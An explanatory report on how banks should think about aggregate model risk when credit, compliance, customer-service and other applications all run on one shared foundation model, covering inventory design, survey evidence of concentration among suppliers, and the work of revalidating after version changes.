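# Aggregate model risk in banks when many business functions share one foundation model

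## What is model risk, and what makes it aggregate?

Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a sound one. Aggregate model risk is the risk from all of a bank's models together, including anything that can make several of them fail at once. Since 2011, US banks have mostly managed model risk one model at a time, giving each model its own owner, register entry and tests. That approach suits a bank with hundreds of separate models. Many banks now use one foundation model for credit, fraud, compliance, customer service and software work. This is a general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model (which reads and writes text), that an outside company trains and supplies. For those banks, the extent to which models can fail together matters much more.

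### Models and how they cause losses

The usual definition of a model comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input component that brings in data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form managers can use.

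A credit score is the most familiar case. The input is a person's borrowing record, the processing is a statistical relation between such records and later default, and the report is a single number that a lender compares with a cut-off. Banks often buy scores instead of building them. The OCC noted in its examiner booklet *Model Risk Management* (2021) that these generic models rest on data pooled from many lenders, and that the bank's own staff have no part in choosing the variables.

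A stress-test model estimates what a bank would lose in a recession that has not happened. The Federal Reserve runs a set of these models every year. As the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the process, data from the banks (32 of them in 2026) go in together with an invented scenario, and projected losses, revenues and capital ratios come out. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) set out with the results, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall 30% and commercial property prices fall 39%. For most types of loan the calculation multiplies three quantities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*:

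loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost in a default × balance owed at default

A $200,000 mortgage with a 3% chance of default and a 25% loss if default comes would add $1,500 to the projected total.

The simplest way for a model to cause a loss is to be wrong. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives. In its own report, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The spreadsheet calculated value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a chosen level of probability. An error in one formula made the estimate too low, so the position looked safer than it was.

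A correct model can do similar damage when a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. The Federal Reserve and OCC had two cases in mind. A bank may deliberately apply an existing model to a new product or market, or it may keep using a model as before after customers and markets have changed. A less obvious case is a credit score that ranks borrowers well by risk but gives a poor estimate of how many will default. A bank can safely use that score to decide whom to turn down, but if it uses the same score to decide how much money to set aside for losses, it may set aside too little.

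### The standard routine

Bankers know the 2011 guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. Earlier US guidance had focused on validation, which means critically assessing whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. SR 11-7 widened the focus to a model's whole life and set the pattern that large US banks still follow. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI, but it keeps the same basic steps.

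The routine begins with the model inventory, the bank's register of its models. An entry records the model's purpose, owner, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, and the dates of past and planned validations. The owner is accountable for the model's performance and usually works in the business unit that uses it. In 2011 the agencies also asked that one party keep a firm-wide inventory, partly to help the bank assess its aggregate model risk. They wanted the bank to list any variation of a model that needed its own validation as a separate model and cross-reference it to related models. The OCC's 2021 booklet, which the agency has since withdrawn, suggested also recording whether one model's output serves as another's input.

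The bank then rates each model's materiality, or how much the model matters to the bank. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on the model's output, which the bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. The rating determines how strictly the bank controls the model. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for signs that it is becoming important.

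Developers start testing a model while they are still building it. They try it on data they held back and on time periods they did not use to build it, and feed it extreme values to find where it fails. Under the 2011 guidance, they should also check how its results affect any other model that uses them as inputs.

Validation repeats some of this work with different people, generally staff who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. They first assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense and the data suit the purpose. For a credit score, that includes checking whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own customers. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's output with what later happened, for example by checking whether roughly 2% of borrowers defaulted in a group the model gave a 2% chance of default. Ongoing monitoring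 continues the assessment after the model goes into use, because products, customers and markets change. If monitoring shows that staff frequently overrule the model and that their judgment keeps improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

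All these steps rest on a principle that supervisors call effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get them addressed. Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator who excels at mathematics but has no influence in the bank can write a correct report that nobody acts on.

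### What makes the risk aggregate

Nearly everything in that routine deals with one model at a time. The exception is a short passage in the 2011 guidance, in which the agencies asked banks to consider aggregate model risk too. They listed its sources as interactions and dependencies among models, "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies", and anything else that might harm several models at once. SR 26-2 cut the guidance from 21 pages to 12 but kept this list almost word for word. Neither text includes a formula for aggregate model risk or a worked example. The Federal Reserve's own stress-test models provide useful examples because the Fed publishes how they fit together.

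Model risk aggregates partly because some models depend on the output of others. When a borrower defaults on a home-equity loan, the lender with the first mortgage on the house is paid before the home-equity lender. The Federal Reserve therefore estimates what is left for the home-equity lender by taking the expected sale proceeds from its first-mortgage models and subtracting the first mortgage. Suppose, ignoring costs and interest, that the house sells for $200,000 and the first mortgage is $180,000. A lender owed $40,000 on a home-equity loan recovers $20,000 and loses $20,000. If the first-mortgage model predicts a sale price of $210,000, which is 5% too high, the home-equity model will predict a loss of only $10,000, half the true figure, even though its own calculation is correct. Trading has a similar chain. According to the OCC's 2021 booklet, a value-at-risk model needs the fair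 value of the trading book, which can depend heavily on separate pricing models.

Models can also share a common assumption without passing anything to one another. The Federal Reserve uses a single path for house prices in its models for first mortgages, home-equity loans, car loans, commercial property loans and operational losses such as fraud and lawsuits. It chooses that path as part of a hypothetical recession, so the path is not a forecast that can turn out wrong. But a bank might use its own house-price forecast in a similar set of models to decide how much to set aside for bad loans. If that forecast is too optimistic, the credit models will tend to understate losses together, and the bank cannot count on one model's error to offset another's. Five validators, each reviewing one model, could all accept the forecast as a reasonable input and pass their models.

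Models can share data and methods in the same way. The Federal Reserve's mortgage, home-equity, credit-card and car-loan models all use borrowers' credit scores, so a general drift in what a given score means would affect all four. These four and the commercial property model also estimate default with logistic regression, a statistical technique that fits a curve to past defaults. If defaults in a very deep recession rose faster than such curves allow, all five models could underestimate them.

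The last item on the list covers what the other two leave out. A model that scores card applicants and a model that predicts how long depositors leave their money in the bank may share no input, method or author, but a power failure at the data center can still stop both. In a pandemic both models keep running, but they were trained on data from customers in ordinary times, and those customers all change their behavior in the same month. The OCC told its examiners to look at how banks planned for both kinds of event.

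### How a bank builds on a foundation model

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In training, the model typically sees enormous amounts of text with some words hidden and learns to predict them. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. A foundation model is incomplete, as Bommasani and colleagues stressed, and somebody has to adapt it before it does a particular job, whereas a credit score is finished when the bank buys it. A foundation model is also extremely expensive to train, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) attributes sharing to this cost, which only repeated use recovers.

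An application is one business use of the model. For example, one application might draft credit memos, which set out the case for and against a loan to a company. The bank writes instructions in ordinary language telling the model to summarize the accounts, list any breach of the loan terms, and say when a figure is missing. The bank's software sends these instructions to the model with every request. A search program adds the company's latest accounts and the relevant pages of the bank's credit policy, so that the model works from those documents and relies less on what it learned in training. The bank may also give the model tools, which are other programs it can use. The model writes a request for a calculation or a database lookup, for example, and the bank's software carries it out and returns the result.

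Unlike any of the above, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand past memos that the bank considers good, so that its output becomes more like them.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Command of language, general knowledge, habits of reasoning | The developer, meaning the company that trains it: training data, method, release and retirement of versions |
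| Fine-tuning | A closer fit to one task | Divided: the bank picks the examples, while the developer supplies the starting model and often runs the training |
| Instructions | The task and its limits | The bank |
| Retrieved documents | Facts about the customer and the bank's rules | The bank |
| Tools | Calculations, lookups, actions in other systems | The bank, which decides what each application may call |
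| Checks and human review | A last chance to catch errors | The bank |

The division is not always this clear. A bank that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines and keep the same version for as long as it likes, although someone else trained it. A bank that buys finished software with a foundation model inside may not control the model's instructions either.

Now suppose the same bank has a second application, which reviews business customers for signs of money laundering, and a third, which summarizes customer calls. Each belongs to a different department and uses different documents, so the inventory may well list them as three models, but all three depend on one shared model. They may also depend on each other, if the money-laundering application uses the call summaries without checking their accuracy.

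The three applications also share assumptions, data and methods, and to a greater degree than the credit models do. Five credit models that use the same house-price forecast still have five sets of equations, whereas the three applications run on the same weights unless the bank has fine-tuned them separately. Suppose the shared model sometimes reads a figure in parentheses, which is how accountants write negative numbers, as positive. The credit memo could then report a loss as a profit, and the money-laundering review could miss a loss in another customer's accounts. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that flaws in a foundation model "are blindly inherited by all adapted models". That probably overstates what users see, since good instructions or a calculator tool might correct the misreading in one application but not in another. Bank staff can test the effect of a house-price forecast by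 lowering it by a tenth and running all the models again, but they have no equivalent number to change for a tendency to misread parentheses.

Other factors that could affect several models at once can come from the developer, even when the model has no fault. If the developer replaces the version that the three applications use, all three change on a date it chose, and an outage at the developer would stop them all.

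## How far do banks already depend on a few foundation models?

Most large banks in the euro area now use generative AI, and surveys of financial firms find that a few developers supply most of the foundation models. It is much less clear how many applications inside one bank run on the same model, because published figures cover the number of firms, systems and suppliers but don't show which systems share a model.

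Banks can depend on a few suppliers in three ways: many applications in one bank may run on one model, many banks may use one developer, and many developers may run their models on one company's cloud. Industry figures on developers' shares don't measure the first kind of dependence. A bank with a single OpenAI chatbot adds to OpenAI's share even though it has no other applications sharing the model, while a bank with forty applications on a little-known developer's model barely shows up in the figures.

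### The UK survey of 2026

The most recent large survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. It was open to all firms until 31 July (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so respondents were self-selected. Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full version (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). They included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, so none of the headline percentages describes banks alone.

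The survey counts AI systems, which earlier rounds called use cases. A system is roughly one application, and the count includes older kinds of AI that don't involve foundation models. The table compares the 2026 results with those of the two previous rounds. Most of the earlier figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 2026 figures come from DIGIT and Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

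| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third parties' share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third parties' share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all systems | – | 16% | 7% |
| Three largest cloud suppliers' share | above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model suppliers' share | 18% | 44% | – |

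The third row matters most for a bank's total risk. In 2024 outside suppliers provided about the same share of the most important (high-materiality) systems as of all systems, but by 2026 they provided a clearly larger share of the high-materiality ones. These externally supplied high-materiality systems make up only a little under 4% of all reported systems (53% of 7%), and their number is growing more slowly than the rest. Wraight notes that the number of high-materiality systems rose between the two surveys even as their share fell by more than half, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled. Some of that growth reflects the larger sample, which rose from 118 firms to 196.

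According to DIGIT, the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison with earlier rounds. Comparisons also need caution because ten firms account for 43% of all the systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. If two or three of the largest firms changed how they rate materiality, or began to list separately systems they had previously grouped together, the percentages could move by several points without any change in the systems firms run.

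The 39% figure probably understates dependence on outside developers. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems in 2026, so at least 17% of all systems (56% minus 39%) were generative but not counted by firms as third-party. Few financial firms train their own foundation models. In a separate global survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), 63% of financial firms had internal workflows built on external foundation models. The most likely explanation is that many UK firms count an application as their own if they wrote its instructions and software, even when somebody else trained the underlying model. Firms depend less on outside developers for any of these applications that run on open-weight models on their own machines.

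Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems developed in-house, and Wraight adds that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Because the 24% and the 81% add up to more than 100%, some firms must have given both answers, so the 81% is not the share of firms that do no checking of their own. Still, 54% said that applying model risk principles to vendors' models was a governance difficulty, more than chose any other. Critical third-party dependencies were a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and respondents expect that share to reach 63% within one to three years.

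### Many banks on one developer

The UK regulators' best-known measure of concentration among model suppliers dates from 2024, when they asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three model suppliers named most often accounted for 44% of all the names, up from 18% in 2022. Neither DIGIT nor Wraight gives a 2026 figure.

The 44% figure could reflect very different levels of dependence on one developer. Suppose ten banks each name three model suppliers, making thirty mentions, of which the top three suppliers receive about thirteen. One developer might serve all ten banks, with the other two suppliers sharing the remaining three mentions. A fault at that developer would then reach every bank. If the three suppliers instead served four or five banks each, a fault at the largest would reach about half of the banks. The figure also covers suppliers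 of every kind of AI model, and foundation models were only 17% of use cases at the time.

The Cambridge survey is more relevant because it asked firms which developers' foundation models they use. Among the 144 traditional institutions that answered (such as banks and insurers, rather than newer technology-based firms), 64% used OpenAI, 47% Google and 24% Anthropic, while only 9% used no foundation model. Use was more concentrated among the technology-based firms, 85% of which used OpenAI. Researchers from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in the same report that five providers account for over 80% of the models respondents use. In the published counts for financial firms, the share is slightly lower, at about 79% of mentions of the ten developers in the chart.

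Those percentages show what share of firms use each developer's models, and firms could select any number of developers. By the published counts, traditional institutions that used any foundation model used 2.4 developers on average. A bank that runs all its customer service on OpenAI's model counts the same as one where a small team is trying it out. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also cautions that respondents volunteered and described themselves, and that smaller institutions were relatively common. Only 49 of its 352 financial firms had more than 5,000 employees. Fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and the Centre expects the developers' shares to have shifted since.

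Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks, the group that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, use generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), a Brussels Times report on a speech that ECB President Christine Lagarde gave in Frankfurt on 30 September. The figure does not show which developers' models the banks use. In the speech, Lagarde also gave an example of what can happen when users rely on a few developers. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting Europe off. Access to one model returned weeks later, but the other remained available only to organizations vetted by the US administration. Any European banks that used either model would have lost it at the same moment, however well each had tested its own applications.

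Counting suppliers probably also gives only a lower limit on how many banks share a model. Two banks may buy compliance software from different vendors that both build on the same foundation model, and neither bank would name that model's developer in a survey. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members of an industry group that advises the Bank and the FCA treated dependence on a few critical vendors as one source of risk and the use of the same or similar models, even from different vendors, as another. In the 2024 UK survey, firms put embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over the next three years.

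### Many developers on one cloud

In the UK survey, the three largest suppliers hold 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. This figure doesn't measure dependence on AI models, though people sometimes quote it that way. A bank may rent storage and computing power from one of the three to run its own fraud model, without using a foundation model. The rise from 73% is modest, and the 2022 share was also above 73%, so the three surveys show no clear trend.

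The pattern is similar globally. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that the top three cloud companies serve more than 80% of financial firms. Among traditional institutions, 43% used Microsoft's cloud and 29% used Amazon's. In the same group, 35% ran at least some AI on their own premises or in a local cloud.

These figures cover the clouds that financial firms use themselves, so they don't show how many developers depend on one cloud. The nearest measure comes from the Cambridge survey, in which 55% of 142 companies that sell AI products to the financial sector used Amazon's cloud. Most of those companies are small and few train foundation models, so the result is better evidence about vendors of finished software than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

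If a bank keeps a second developer's model as a backup but reaches both models through the same cloud account, an outage at the cloud company could make both unavailable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the three main clouds, also offer foundation models of their own, so a bank that counts its suppliers by company name may list one supplier where it has two dependencies. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June 2026 meeting at which a workshop on concentration reported that there were few alternatives for either models or computing power. The workshop based this partly on a survey within its members' own professional network, which is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

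### Many applications on one model

Supervisors agree that generative AI has spread across functions inside banks. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech for the ECB, named three main areas: IT operations, including coding; legal and document analysis; and front-line work such as customer support. Machado sees AI becoming part of banks' daily operations and no longer confined to specialist modeling teams. The 2026 UK survey is consistent with this. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems and no other area for more than 11%, so the rest must cover at least seven other areas.

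These sources do not show how many applications share a model. The 2024 UK survey counted use cases for each firm, and foundation-model use cases for each business area, but not use cases for each model. The Cambridge survey recorded which developers a firm used, but not how many applications ran on each developer's models. The press coverage of the 2026 UK survey does not give this count either.

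In 2024 the median large UK bank had 39 AI use cases, and the median international bank operating in the UK had 49. If 17% of those used foundation models, as in the whole sample, each bank had roughly seven or eight such applications. In 2026 the share of generative AI was 56%. Applying that share to the same 39 use cases gives about 22, and the true number is probably higher because banks have added systems since 2024. If a bank with 22 such applications uses three developers, at least one must supply eight or more of them.

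The estimate is crude. It applies an average for all kinds of firm to large banks, and eight applications from one developer might run on two or three different models. It still suggests that internal sharing is normal at large banks, and that the number of applications involved is more likely to be in the tens than in the hundreds, at least as firms count systems in surveys. They might count a general assistant that thousands of employees use for different tasks as a single system.

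How much a bank would lose if those applications failed together depends on what they do, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. In 2024 firms rated 71% of foundation-model use cases as low materiality and 12% as high, slightly lower ratings than they gave AI use cases in general. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most common technique at the time, accounting for 32% of all AI use cases. Banks often use it for credit and fraud, so some of their most consequential models probably did not use a foundation model. Of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or executing trades.

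But each of those materiality ratings covers only one application. Twenty applications that a bank rates as low could all depend on the same model, and no survey counts how many do. Regulators mostly lack the data to count them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only a fraction of financial regulators collect data on their firms' outside AI suppliers, and that nearly half have no plans to start within two years. A bank could count them itself by recording the underlying model and version in each inventory entry, provided the vendors of its finished software are willing to disclose which model they use.

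## What goes wrong when validation built for separate models meets one shared model?

Validation begins with an entry in the model inventory, so a bank first has to decide what counts as one model. The answer is obvious for a credit score, but with a foundation model the bank can make one entry for the shared model, one for each application, or both. WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* reports that executives are still deciding whether applications built on large language models are models at all. Their choice affects what validators test and whether anyone adds up how much of the bank's business depends on the shared model.

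### Three ways to list the same system

The three applications described earlier draft credit memos, review business customers for money laundering and summarize customer calls. If the bank makes a single entry for the model they share, managers can see that all three depend on one developer. But the entry has only one purpose, one owner and one materiality rating. A rating high enough for the credit memos would put the call summaries under the strictest controls, while a rating that suits the call summaries would leave the credit memos with too little testing. New applications don't need new entries, so the bank could go from three applications to thirty without anyone having to reconsider the rating.

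If the bank makes one inventory entry per application, validators can test what matters for each use, such as whether the figures in a credit memo match the company's accounts. But the entries look unrelated unless they name the underlying model. If they don't name it, and the credit memo validators discover that the model misreads figures in parentheses, nothing in the inventory would lead them to warn the anti-money-laundering team.

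The third way is to give the shared model a parent entry and link a child entry to it for each application. This extends the 2011 US guidance, which asked banks to cross-reference related models. Commerzbank describes a similar approach in PwC's *Every Model Matters*. Its inventory lists the system, the model and the use case so that staff can classify models and systems independently.

| Inventory design | What managers can see | What they can miss |
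|---|---|---|
| One entry for the shared model | Dependence on one developer | Differences between uses; growth in the number of uses |
| One entry per application | Purpose, owner, data and controls of each use | The total that depends on the model; weaknesses that validators found elsewhere |
| Parent entry with linked children | Both of the above | Applications that feed each other; vendors' software with an undisclosed model inside |

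Even with linked entries, a manager won't see that the anti-money-laundering application relies on the call summaries unless the bank also records links between child entries. Applications with the same parent may also run on different versions of the model, so each child entry needs a version field.

### Three hundred low ratings

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a bank runs 300 applications on one model. Each is used in decisions worth $20 million a year, and the bank has rated each one low risk. The earlier estimate for a large UK bank was far lower, at about 22 applications, but the trade publication Risk.net, on its *Risk Management* page, describes banks as having to manage hundreds or even thousands of new applications.

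Suppose the bank rates a model medium if it is used in $100 million of decisions a year, and high at $1 billion. Every application falls far below $100 million, so the owners who rated theirs low applied the rule correctly. Together, the applications are used in $6 billion of decisions (300 × $20 million), six times the threshold for a high rating. But the bank keeps one entry per application, so the shared model has no entry of its own and the bank has never rated it as material.

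The $6 billion total is a good reason to examine the shared model, but it is not an estimate of what the bank could lose. Most decisions would probably still be right if the model developed a fault, and the total counts some decisions twice, for instance when a call summary feeds a money-laundering review of the same customer. The risk also depends on what the 300 applications do. It is much lower if they only tidy the wording of letters about decisions that staff have already made than if they summarize the evidence for those decisions.

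Low ratings also make a small, widespread deterioration hard to notice. Suppose the average decision is worth $20,000, so each application handles 1,000 a year, or 250 a quarter. At a 2% error rate, each application makes five errors a quarter. If a new version raises the rate to 3% everywhere, the typical owner will see seven or eight errors and may well attribute the difference to chance. Across all 300 applications, the quarterly count would rise from 1,500 to 2,250, which is much too large an increase to be chance, but only someone who collected the counts in one place would see it.

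### The load from version changes

A validation result applies only to the model version that the validators tested, so a bank has to revalidate every application when the developer replaces that version. If the developer does this twice a year, a bank with 300 applications needs 600 revalidations. At three person-days each, that is 1,800 person-days, or a year's work for about eight full-time staff at 220 days each.

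Banks normally put far less work into validating models they rate as lower-tier. In a survey by RMA, a US association for bank risk managers, just over half of banks validated these models every five years. On that schedule, 300 applications would need 60 validations a year, which would take less than one full-time validator. If the shared model changed version twice a year and every application had to be revalidated each time, the work would be ten times as much. Half of the banks validated even their highest-tier models only every two years, so a high-tier application on the shared model could go through four version changes between validations.

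The work also comes in bursts. If the developer gives three months' notice before it withdraws the old version, the bank has roughly 60 working days to do 900 person-days of testing, which would occupy 15 people. The bank may also get no notice. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, told Singapore's central bank that its members worry about vendors frequently changing their AI products without notifying them.

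These figures depend heavily on the number of applications. A bank with 22 would need 44 revalidations a year, or 132 person-days, which an existing team could probably absorb. But few teams seem to have much spare capacity. Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* describes an early 2026 survey of 79 model risk leaders, in which every bank reported having more models than two years earlier. Risk.net's benchmarking study of 44 banks, summarized on its *Model risk* page, found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources.

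### Owners, purposes and unreviewed uses

In the standard routine, a model's owner is responsible for its performance. The head of credit can rewrite the instructions for the credit memo application or stop using the application, but can't correct the shared model's weights or postpone a version change. The people who manage the contract with the developer may be able to postpone the change for a while, but they may not know how it would affect credit memos. If a new version writes better call summaries but worse credit memos, someone has to decide whether the whole bank should switch to it. An inventory with one entry per application lists 300 owners, each of whom can decide only for their own application.

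Banks have not settled who that should be. According to WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management*, some treat AI as a model risk for specialist teams, while others treat it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders. Most banks in the *Model risk* study had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was still fragmented. Even when a committee writes the policy on version changes, one person needs the authority to hold a version back.

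A shared model's purpose field is also hard to fill in usefully. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, points out that earlier machine-learning models each solved one specific problem, whereas developers don't design generative models for any particular one. A bank could enter "drafting and analyzing text," but that would describe every application and give validators no standard to test against. An error in one document out of fifty might be tolerable in first drafts of internal emails, but not in letters that tell customers why the bank refused them a loan.

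*Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* notes that validation has long assumed a model gives a stable, repeatable output for given inputs. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and sometimes the substance changes too. How much variation is acceptable depends on the use.

Materiality ratings can also go out of date when one application starts to use another's output. The bank may have rated the call summaries low because staff used them only as a reminder of what a customer wanted. Once the anti-money-laundering team treats them as evidence, mistakes in them matter more, but the summary application has not changed, so its owner has no obvious reason to review the rating. A cautious rule would be to rate an application at least as high as the most important application that relies on it, unless that application checks what it receives. Although the industry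 group ASIFMA mostly wanted lighter rules, it asked for more guidance on how risks build up along a chain of AI agents.

Some uses never reach the inventory. An employee with a general AI assistant can paste in a company's accounts and ask whether it could repay a loan. That is close to what the credit memo application does, but without the application's instructions, copy of the credit policy or tests. Because nobody has built any software, the bank has no natural point at which to ask for an inventory entry. The bank could find such uses in logs of what staff type into the assistant, but few banks read these logs systematically. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that only one bank in the benchmarking study, a specialist European lender, recorded and reviewed every prompt and output. Roughly half kept logs, but mainly for audits and for investigations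 after something had gone wrong.

A bank may also rate an application's risk as low because a person checks its output. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one bank in five uses tools to monitor whether such checks work, although four of the six global systemically important banks that answered do measure this. Breeden doubts that human checking is reliable, citing psychological research in which people who watch for rare failures become less alert and come to trust the automated answer. If he is right, many low ratings could be too low for the same reason.

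### Assessing the model once and each use in context

A bank can avoid much of the repetition by assessing the shared model once per version, then using those findings when it assesses each application in its own setting. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposed something similar in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026. Risk.net's opinion article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Sharma wants banks to classify both the generative AI system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before use. An industry handbook from Singapore makes a similar distinction. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* says the handbook has separate parts on risks at the level of the organization, the third party and the use case.

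It is difficult to decide which existing findings can be reused for an application. A finding should carry over only if it depends entirely on what the application shares with the original test, usually the weights but not the instructions, documents, tools or users.

| Finding about the shared model | Can an application inherit it? |
|---|---|
| The developer's contract terms, data handling and notice periods | Yes, if the application uses the same contract and hosting |
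| Technical limits, such as the longest document the model accepts | Yes, for the same version and settings |
| A known weakness, such as misreading figures in parentheses | Yes, until the owner shows that the application avoids it |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a document | In part; the damage an attacker could do depends on the application's tools |
| Good results on general tests of accuracy | No; they are a reason to try the model, but the owner must still test the task |

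Faults found in the shared model are more likely to carry over between applications than good results are. If validators find that the model misreads negative numbers, every owner whose application handles accounts should assume that it has the same fault. But an owner whose application receives poorly scanned pages in another language can't assume that the model will read them well just because it read accounts well in validation.

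Whatever the first assessment showed, the owner of each application has to assess its accuracy on the bank's own documents, the quality of its search results and its treatment of different groups of customers. The owner also has to establish what the application's tools allow it to do, whether human reviewers catch its mistakes, and how much harm an uncaught mistake would cause. An application that runs on fine-tuned weights can reuse fewer of the first assessment's findings, because fine-tuning may have removed an old weakness or introduced a new one. All reused findings about the model's behavior expire when the model's version changes.

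Child applications should not inherit the parent's materiality rating either. If they did, 300 low-rated applications would all be rated high because of the $6 billion total, and the bank would have to validate each to the strictest standard. The parent's rating should determine how thoroughly the bank tests the shared model, controls version changes and plans for an outage. Each application's own rating can then determine how much additional testing it gets.

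How much work this saves depends on how many applications need full revalidation after a version change. Suppose the shared assessment takes 60 person-days per version, a quick check of each application against saved test cases takes half a day, and one application in ten then needs the full three-day revalidation. Over two version changes, the shared assessments take 120 days, the quick checks 300 and the full revalidations 180. The total of 600 is a third of the original 1,800. With the other assumptions unchanged, the two-level approach saves work unless more than about three-quarters of the applications need full revalidation. The quick checks require every application owner to have saved good test cases, which someone has to write by hand for a tool that summarizes calls.

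Some bankers reject the first level. "You cannot validate a foundation model," the head of AI at a large global bank says in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. That is largely right in the usual sense of validation, because validators test a model against a purpose and the shared model has no single purpose. Sharma agrees that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional way. Breeden would have banks document their own prompts and fine-tuning data rather than try to audit a developer's proprietary model. But without passing or failing the model, a first-level assessment can still give 300 owners a common list of its limits and known weaknesses. The bank would have to compile that list largely by testing outputs, since it can't inspect the model.

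### What banks do now

Most large banks don't validate language models automatically. Of the 13 banks Risk.net canvassed for *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did so by default, according to the summary on the *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk. Most banks had classified Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar applications as productivity tools rather than models, which let them skip validation and deploy them quickly.

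The article appeared on 13 April 2026. New US guidance that leaves out generative AI followed four days later, so some banks may have changed their practice since. The published result also doesn't show what the two banks treat as one model. A bank that validates Copilot once, as a single tool, and a bank that validates every use of it could both say they validate by default.

The effect of adding 300 applications depends on how many models a bank already has. According to the *Model risk* page, some model risk teams in the 44-bank study manage only 25 to 74 models, while one global US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999. Adding 300 applications would increase the largest inventory by 6% to 12%. A team with 74 models would end up with five times as many, although a bank of that size is less likely to have 300 applications. Fewer than 30% of European banks have integrated generative AI and AI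 agents into their model risk frameworks, according to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*.

The three German banks in PwC's paper have chosen different arrangements, of which Commerzbank's is the most integrated. Its data unit keeps the AI inventory accurate and complete, while its model risk team sets the standards, validates independently and decides the final classification.

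Deka, which provides securities services, deliberately runs AI governance and model governance as two parallel systems. Its paper on the approach argues that changes to regulated risk models can be slow and may need a supervisor's approval, whereas AI applications have to change quickly, and that the EU's AI Act regulates a system according to its intended use. The paper suggests building the AI inventory on the existing software inventory and adding only the system's risk class and the bank's legal role under the Act. Neither addition identifies the underlying model, so unless the software inventory already records it, a bank that followed this advice could meet the Act's requirements and still be unable to list the applications that share a model.

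KfW, a development bank, records AI use cases in its application inventory and models in a separate one, and regularly compares the two. No department is responsible for AI use cases across the bank, because KfW thinks centralizing too early could hold back a field that is still changing. But it has created the role of "AI accelerator", who is supposed to keep an overview of all AI use cases and coordinate similar ones. That person would be well placed to count how many use cases depend on each model. The banks' own staff wrote these case studies, so the studies are better evidence of how each bank has organized the work than of how well the arrangement catches errors.

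### How much checking low-risk tools need

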